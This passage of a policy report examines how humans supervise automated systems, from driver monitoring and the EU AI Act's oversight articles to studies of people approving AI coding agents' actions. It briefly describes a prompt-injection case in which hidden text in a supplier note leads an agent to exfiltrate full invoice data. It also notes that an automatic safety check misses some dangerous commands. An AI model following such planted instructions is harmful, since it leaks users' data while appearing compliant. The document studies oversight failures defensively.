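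NTSB concludes that monitoring is only one approach and that giving the driver something to do is a stronger one. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) describe a system that shares the steering. The driver can easily push the car a little to one side, and the car follows the middle of the lane less exactly. Drivers can feel the imperfection, and they stay more engaged. Manufacturers will find it hard to sell a car that deliberately steers slightly worse, and the approach cannot work in a hands-off system. But it addresses the cause of inattention, which a warning only interrupts.

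### The Autopilot recall

American regulators have tried once, on a large scale, to fix inattention by adding warnings. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot for a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on the steering assistance or used it off the motorway, and suspended the assistance for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

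When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the crashes it analysed, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more. The agency described Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged as too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

On the same day, the agency opened a review of whether the recall had worked. It gave three reasons: crashes in cars that already had the update, the results of its own early tests, and Tesla's statement that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. The third reason matters because a safety measure that inattentive drivers can switch off will mostly protect drivers who already pay attention.

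At the time, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Those crashes justified asking questions but could not show that the update had failed, because some would have happened even if it had halved the risk. To judge the update, the agency needed crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* reports that federal monitoring of the software changes continued into 2025. A carmaker can send new warnings to two million cars within days, but the regulator was still checking their effect more than a year later.

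The recall would have been a good opportunity for an experiment. If Tesla had sent the update to a random half of the cars a few weeks before the rest, the effect of the extra alerts would be much clearer. Large updates go out in stages anyway, so some owners would have waited for the safety fix regardless, and choosing the order at random would not have lengthened the average wait.

### Forty-three videos

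In 2026 NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who had stopped supervising their cars, 17 of them from that year. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. News reports differ on what the videos show. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, says all 43 appear to show people asleep, while Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, writes "asleep or otherwise distracted".

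Neither version gives a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of assisted driving the 43 videos were drawn from or what share of sleeping drivers end up in posted videos. Some of the videos may be staged, since a sleeping driver attracts viewers. The 17 from 2026 may reflect more sleeping, more Teslas with the system, or more people who know such videos are popular. A count of 43 is consistent with either a few reckless drivers showing off or thousands of people who nap on the way to work every day.

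The videos are better evidence for a narrower claim, that drivers can defeat the monitor. Popa reports that owners have used sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves held up to the camera. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the car drives. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. This is one man's opinion, but it matches UNECE's warning that drivers supervise a system less as it improves.

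Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, took up the findings in a letter to the transportation secretary. He asked five questions and set a deadline of 30 September, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. One concern was whether the camera works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". He is right to treat this as a different kind of problem. Encouraging a sleepy supervisor to use more automation may keep the car in its lane, but it makes the supervisor's job duller and leaves the car with someone in no state to supervise it.

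With owners' consent, manufacturers could measure how often monitored drivers fall asleep by having people review cabin footage from a random sample of journeys. They could then publish the number of sleeping spells per thousand hours. The reviewers would need the footage, not just the monitor's log, because the log leaves out every driver who fooled the monitor.

### Fewer crashes?

IIHS researcher Cicchino (2024) found no convincing evidence that assistance systems as a whole reduce crashes. That doesn't settle whether monitoring makes them safer. Settling it would require comparing assisted driving with a good monitor to assisted driving with a poor one or none, but few manufacturers sell the same car both ways.

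American crash reports are a weak basis for such a comparison. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was on within the previous 30 seconds, but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB called. The data the cars sent to Ford did not include whether the airbags had deployed. NTSB concludes that the federal database is probably incomplete. Manufacturers also differ in how they learn of crashes, so a company with better data connections may look more dangerous than one that hears only from customers.

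The crash counts are also small. Suppose better monitoring cuts crashes by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study with two equal groups of cars would need about 350 crashes in the group with the ordinary monitor and 280 in the other. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025.

A study could use more frequent events instead, such as emergency braking or late corrections by the driver. It would be better to measure how often the assistance makes a mistake and how quickly the driver corrects it, since the monitor is supposed to make those corrections faster. Cars already record some of this. The BlueCruise unit in the Philadelphia car stored gaze, speed, warnings and the distance to the vehicle ahead five times a second. However, it kept only the last two seconds before the crash, and the same type of unit in San Antonio recorded nothing.

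## What AI law asks of human supervisors

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, but it sets no time limits or pass marks like those for driver monitoring. Article 14 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market, to design it so that people can supervise it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system in its work, to appoint suitable supervisors. In the accounts office, the provider would be the software company that sells the payment agents, and the deployer would be the wholesaler. Neither article places a duty on the clerk, just as the UN regulation on driver assistance places none on the driver.

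### Which agents count as high-risk

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

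The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes a Commission FAQ under which the rules for AI systems also apply to agents. An agent's status therefore depends on its purpose, regardless of how much it does without a human. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk. An agent that prepares supplier payments normally isn't, so the clerk's work falls outside both articles, even though the agent could lose the wholesaler a great deal of money in an afternoon.

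Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. A wholesaler that buys an all-purpose office agent might therefore be deploying a high-risk system, while a competitor with an invoice-only agent is not, even though their clerks do the same job. The rule is a sensible way to stop providers from evading the law with a line of small print, but it makes the duty of oversight depend on how the provider presents the system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

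A provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of that system.

Having a human reviewer does not remove a recruitment agent's high-risk status, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But Freshfields, another law firm, notes that human involvement may support an argument that the system is exempt because it does only limited or preparatory work. This creates an awkward incentive for providers to argue that the recruiter makes the real decision, because if the argument succeeds, they no longer have to help the recruiter supervise the agent. Before accepting that argument, an authority should at least find out how often recruiters depart from the agent's ranking.

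Firms can also become providers without meaning to. If the wholesaler started using its invoice agents to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The invoice agents are not high-risk, but AI software that monitored the clerk's performance probably would be, because Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers.

### Later dates for old and new systems

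Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety components of products, under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
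| Systems already on the market by the new date | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the generous exception for older systems, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 may go on selling the same type and model without complying with Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. This condition is easier to apply to a machine than to an agent whose underlying AI model the provider replaces several times a year. A new model makes different mistakes, which supervisors have to learn, so an authority would have good reason to treat the replacement as a significant change. Providers will have reason to disagree, because a significant change would end their exemption.

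### Cars stay under vehicle law

The Act leaves cars almost entirely to the type-approval system. *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the EU's two main vehicle regulations in Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

The Act still affects vehicles indirectly. When the European Commission adopts certain future rules on AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds this duty to the vehicle-safety regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* shows the same sentence being added to the type-approval law. Both amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, so Article 14 can already influence vehicle rules more than a year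 before any provider has to comply with it.

Vehicle regulators seem to have little to gain from Article 14, because their own rules on supervision are much more precise. The Omnibus also lets member states allow tests of AI-enabled vehicles in real conditions to check whether they meet the Act's requirements. Someone may therefore have to work out how to test compliance with Article 14 for cars before anyone does so for AI used in offices.

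### What a tester could do with Article 14

Article 14 begins with a broad requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The UN regulation has a similar requirement to keep drivers engaged, but it refers to paragraphs that contain numbers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, instead lists five things that the provider must enable supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider therefore doesn't have to show that supervisors do any of them.

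| Supervisors must be able to | What a test body could check today | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect anomalies | Whether the documents describe the limits and the screen shows what the system is doing | A proxy for understanding, and a pass mark for detecting anomalies |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Whether the provider supplies a warning or training material | Proxy, threshold, procedure and acceptance criterion |
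| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Whether users can explain sample outputs | An agreed procedure and a pass mark |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the controls work in sample cases | A threshold for how long the supervisor has to act |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Whether the stop control works, and how quickly | A time limit, and a definition of the safe state |

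The stop control is the easiest to test. A tester could press it while agents are working through the day's 600 invoices, time how long they take to halt, and check what happened to half-finished payments. But since the clause sets no time limit, the tester would have no basis for failing a system that took ten minutes to stop.

Overriding an output is almost as easy to test, but the clause also mentions reversing it, and the wholesaler may never recover a payment sent to a fraudster. When an action may be impossible to reverse, the right to override it is useful only if the supervisor has enough time to step in before it takes effect. A payment system would need to hold payments for a minimum time, like the notice a car gives before changing lanes by itself, though the hold could last hours.

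To test the clause on interpretation, a provider could show 20 accounts clerks a set of typical outputs and ask what each one means. If the screen shows "92% match", some clerks may think the payment is 92% likely to be correct, when the figure means that 92% of the fields agree. The test would be cheap, and the regulator would only have to choose the questions and the number of clerks who must answer correctly.

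Clause (a) covers both a supervisor's knowledge and their performance. A clerk who can list the agents' weaknesses may still miss a false bank account late in the afternoon. An inspector can approve the documents and the screen without any evidence that a supervisor has ever detected an anomaly.

The clause on automation bias is the hardest to test because it requires awareness, which a banner saying "AI can make mistakes" would arguably provide. Awareness is also the wrong thing to require, since explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent crashes in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues.

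The approval rate would be a poor measure of how well a clerk checks payments. If three of 600 payments are wrong, a clerk who never checks approves all 600 and a perfect clerk approves 597, but so does a clerk who rejects three at random.

A better measure would compare how people judge the same cases with and without the system's answer. Suppose clerks miss 10% of wrong invoices when they check unaided, and 30% when the agents have marked those invoices as verified. The agents' answers have then raised the clerks' miss rate by 20 percentage points. A regulator could set a limit on this increase, although testers would need many wrong invoices to measure it precisely.

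Article 14 contains one rule that an inspector could check from the records. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

This rule prescribes how to check a match but leaves uncertain how many false matches the check will catch. If each of the two reviewers misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 25. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, they still miss one in five. A rule requiring two reviewers for large payments would have the same problem, because a well-forged invoice could fool both.

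### The employer's part

Driver rules concentrate on the manufacturer, but in an office the employer decides how many cases a supervisor gets and what happens to one who stops the work. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, and some of them are easier to check than anything in Article 14.

| The deployer must | What a test body could check today | What is missing |
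| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Whether practice matches the instructions | Any guarantee that the instructions contain limits |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Training records and job descriptions | A test of competence, and a maximum workload |
| Monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it may present a risk | Whether the firm has a procedure | The error rate or event that triggers suspension |
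| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them | Whether a six-month-old log is still there | A requirement that the log show what the supervisor examined |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work | The date and content of the notice | Very little |

Article 14 allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so the provider's instructions could limit a supervisor's workload. A provider could write that one person should approve no more than 200 payments a day, which would give a clerk 126 seconds for each instead of 42. For a high-risk system, Article 26 would then oblige the employer to respect the limit, though the employer could decide how to organise the staff. The wholesaler would need three clerks, so its software supplier has a strong commercial reason to leave the limit out, and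 a regulator would have to require it.

The Act is especially vague about competence. Its general duty on AI literacy also covers deployers of low-risk agents. Since the Omnibus, that duty has required firms to support their staff's learning but not to "guarantee any specific level" of it. Lawmakers wanted to spare small firms a burden, which is reasonable for a shop that uses AI to draft emails. Article 26 still requires people who supervise high-risk systems to have the "necessary" competence, but it gives no way to check whether they do.

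One of the few numbers in either article is six months, the minimum time for keeping logs. If an agent accepts a fraudster's bank details in January and the auditors notice in September, the firm may already have deleted the log. Even if the firm has kept it, the log may record that the clerk clicked "approve" but not whether the clerk had opened the supplier's file.

### Self-assessment without a standard

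Most providers of high-risk agents will sell them without having them tested by an outsider first. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control for every area in Annex III except biometrics, without the involvement of a notified body, the Act's name for an officially designated outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains that the provider verifies its own quality management system and checks its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements.

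AI providers, like American carmakers, certify their own products. Carmakers certify against standards with set test procedures, but an AI provider has to certify that people can effectively oversee its system when there is no agreed way to measure this. Two providers could honestly assess the same product and reach opposite conclusions.

Authorities can investigate once the system is on the market. If one company made both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the investigator is usually the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which can order the company to provide access to the system and an explanation of it. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in the list of codes that describe what a notified body is competent to assess, which allows for assessors who specialise in agents.

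The missing test procedures could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The joint AI committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, has assigned human oversight to a draft called prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency.

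The standards are late, and lawmakers gave the delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026. The lack of a standard has a useful side effect for biometric systems, because a provider with no standard to follow must go to a notified body for assessment. Providers of other Annex III systems may assess themselves whether or not a standard exists.

The content of the standard matters at least as much as its date. Article 14 does not require the standards bodies to put any numbers in it. If they require only a documented process for choosing oversight measures, a provider could gain the presumption of compliance without observing a supervisor at work. To make the five clauses testable, the standard would need a procedure and a pass mark for each. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could include worked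 examples.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has gone further than the EU in describing how humans should supervise AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments. It also warns about automation bias and recommends regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

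This kind of audit comes closer to testing what matters than Article 14's duty to make people aware of their bias, because it checks results. But each organisation decides where to put the checkpoints and how to judge whether they work. The wholesaler could comply by having the clerk approve all 600 payments, which might be worse than having the clerk properly examine 60 risky ones.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work covers security, how agents identify themselves, and how they prove what they are authorised to do. This would help an investigator establish, for example, which agent changed a supplier's bank details and on whose authority. The work lays a foundation for human supervision but does not include a test of the supervisor.

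### Green's objection

Better tests would be of little use if people cannot do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee them effectively. The evidence he reviews suggests that people can't.

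Green argues that the policies fail to help and also do harm. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool causes damage, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Carmakers can blame inattentive drivers in the same way.

His remedy would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirical support for whatever human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

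Article 14 is open to this criticism because a provider can sell a system that allows oversight on paper without showing that anyone can exercise it. Green's case is weaker for private firms. A government agency may impose its errors on people who cannot go elsewhere, but the wholesaler loses its own money when the clerk misses a false invoice. It therefore has a reason to find out how well the clerk checks. That reason disappears when the losses fall on someone else, such as a job applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects.

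Sterz, Baum and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that oversight can be effective if the supervisor has enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, the failures Green describes may come from badly designed jobs.

The four conditions could be applied to the invoice clerk. The clerk has the power to hold any payment, but has poor access to the facts if the screen shows only the agents' summary. Self-control will suffer after hours of nearly identical invoices, and a bonus for speed would undermine the right intentions. An employer could fix most of these problems before the agents start work. But "enough" power and "suitable" access are no more measurable than "effective" oversight, so a regulator can use the conditions to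 decide what to examine but still lacks a measurable standard for passing or failing it.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that supervisors are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around that. His principles include collective decisions and limited terms for overseers. He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. A clerk who must approve each payment is part of the decision, while one who can only recall payments corrects it afterwards. The two clerks need different tests because the first may approve everything without checking, while the second may not review the payments at all.

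None of this is enough to reject Green's demand for evidence, and Laux's distrust of supervisors is another reason for it. The more serious difficulty is practical, because if a provider replaces the model every few months, evidence about how well people supervised the old one may be out of date before the public review has finished. A requirement would have to specify which changes call for a new test, as vehicle regulators do for software updates.

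Demanding perfect supervision would also be unfair, because people made mistakes with invoices before there were agents. Suppose clerks working alone let six wrong payments through each day, and the agents produce only three. The wholesaler is then better off even if its clerk catches none of them, so it can justify the agents without relying on supervision. If it can tolerate only one wrong payment a day, its case depends on the clerk catching two of the three, and Green would require evidence that the clerk does.

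## How people supervise AI agents, and what could be measured

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Programmers were among the first to use agents on a large scale, and their tools record every request, approval and change. A programmer who approves an agent's command does much the same job as a clerk who approves a payment an agent has prepared.

A person can supervise an agent in four main ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, as the clerk does. They can let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, like a driver with a DCAS. They can check the finished work before anyone relies on it. Or they can handle only the cases that the agent, or a separate checking program, refers to them.

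Approval also comes in less tiring forms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Others don't ask for approval while the agent stays inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm. Sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 84%. Sandboxing would help the clerk less, because payments have to go outside the firm.

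### What users of coding agents do

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted around 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

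Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the agent detects that it is uncertain. But an agent that has accepted a fraudster's bank details as genuine has no reason to ask the clerk to check the payment.

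Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how often users approved the agent's requests. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

An approval rate of 97% may be right if 97% of the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

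The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. These stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so they do not explain the decline during it. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the decline, but some of it may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default on several plans. The user now mostly handles exceptions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands, and the EU's drowsiness test has the same gap.

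Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions much more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. This is a bad sign for the AI Act's clause on automation bias, which relies on awareness.

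Poor supervision is partly due to the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

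Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in dropping the approval requirement, because it sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, but its data support that recommendation. Whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene is as hard to test as the requirements in Article 14.

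### When the work doubles

Software companies traditionally rely on reviewing finished work. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a company that set out to double its output with AI.

The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they began using it, adjusting for trends among colleagues whose use hadn't changed.

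The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
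| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share without human review also roughly tripled, so about nine times as many had no human review. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have handled the extra work by clicking "approve".

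That interpretation goes a little further than the data. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Part of the decline was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The study shows that review became thinner at one company, but not that more errors got through. The company's target counted only completed pull requests, so it did not capture the thinner review that came with faster output.

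### Checking without finding

A laboratory experiment can show what reviewers miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

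The table follows the 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect.

| What participants did | Tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28 | 39% |

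Nearly every participant checked something. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, which told them little. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

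A new display can make people more confident in an agent's work without making their judgments much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge the finished work of an agent that operates a web browser. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. Their accuracy hardly changed (77%, against 73% with the old display), but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

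*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the clerk's job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone gives the user no reason to refuse.

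Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 such decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 s |
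| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 s |

People who had more information clearly made better decisions, although even with the best display they let through a quarter of the unsafe requests. The advantage of the linked display over the plain log could be due to chance.

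### How strong is automation bias?

People do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used online workers who were paid by the task and had little reason to be careful.

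This is a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, and it may apply to Anthropic's paid testers too. An experienced clerk whose own firm loses the money should do better than they did. But experts tested on realistic tasks usually know they are in a study, and they seldom have to check hundreds of invoices in a day.

Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. If the clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages approval.

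People may also help even when they catch few errors. In three X-ray experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). Other agents caught many of the rest. But the human noticed that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they collected data.

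### The railway alerter

Railways have long dealt with supervisors who respond without thinking. Many American locomotives have an alerter, a device that checks whether the engineer (the train's driver) is still active. If the engineer uses none of the monitored controls for a set time, the alerter sounds an alarm. If the engineer still doesn't respond, it applies the brakes.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the time by a formula:

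interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ track speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph the calculated interval is 40 seconds, and at 30 mph it is 80. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile, or just over a kilometre, so the rule effectively limits how far a train can travel without a sign of activity. The actual setting must be within ten seconds of the calculated interval. Below 20 mph, the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm.

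This rule is very well written, since an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. But the response it requires is so simple that a person may be able to give it while asleep. After two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in August 1990, the NTSB explained in 1991 that a sleeping person can perceive a familiar signal and react by reflex. The alerter's light flickered about ten seconds before the alarm and was bright enough to see through closed eyelids. The engineer could have touched the wiper switch, which reset the timer, without fully waking up.

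Nobody saw this happen, so it is only a plausible reconstruction. In 1997 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told NTSB that it had begun research on a modification to stop engineers from resetting alerters while dozing. NTSB suspected that the light that comes on before the alarm triggered the reflex, yet that light is now compulsory on newer locomotives.

A machine can also give the response that an alerter requires. In a later collision, both members of a train crew had fallen asleep, and NTSB found that an automatic horn sequencer had kept the alerter from working. The agency issued urgent recommendations on alerters in 2015, according to ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015). Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, which gives FRA guidance to inspectors, calls for a manual reset to restart the timer. This stops the horn sequencer from restarting it, but a crew member can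 still do so by reflex.

### Six things an office could measure

A rule for supervisors of AI agents needs a proxy that is harder to satisfy by habit. The table compares six candidates, using the invoice clerk as the example.

| Proxy | What it captures | How to satisfy it without attention | Cost in privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval clicks | A response from the clerk, or from a script | Click by habit | Low, because the firm needs the record anyway |
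| Time per review | How long the invoice was on the screen | Leave it open and do something else | Moderate, because it reveals every pause |
| Opening the evidence | Whether the supplier's file was on the screen | Open the file and close it again | Moderate, because it logs every document the clerk views |
| Rejections and interruptions | How often the clerk disagreed with the agents | Reject a few payments at random | Low to collect, but managers may use it to rank staff |
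| Answers about the agents' work | What the clerk knows about a payment | Learn the one fact that the questions always ask for | Moderate, because it keeps a record of the clerk's mistakes |
| Gaze | Where the clerk's eyes pointed | Look at the file while thinking about lunch | High, because a camera films the clerk's face all day |

The loss of privacy depends largely on who sees the data. An employer would have to keep some record to prove that supervision took place. It could limit the intrusion by reporting figures for a team instead of a person, though a team average may hide one clerk who never checks the agent's work.

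Approval clicks have the same weakness as the alerter. In Anthropic's experiment, more than 86% of the testers gave the normal response to a dangerous command. A log of approvals helps establish who released a payment, but it is almost worthless as evidence that they checked it first.

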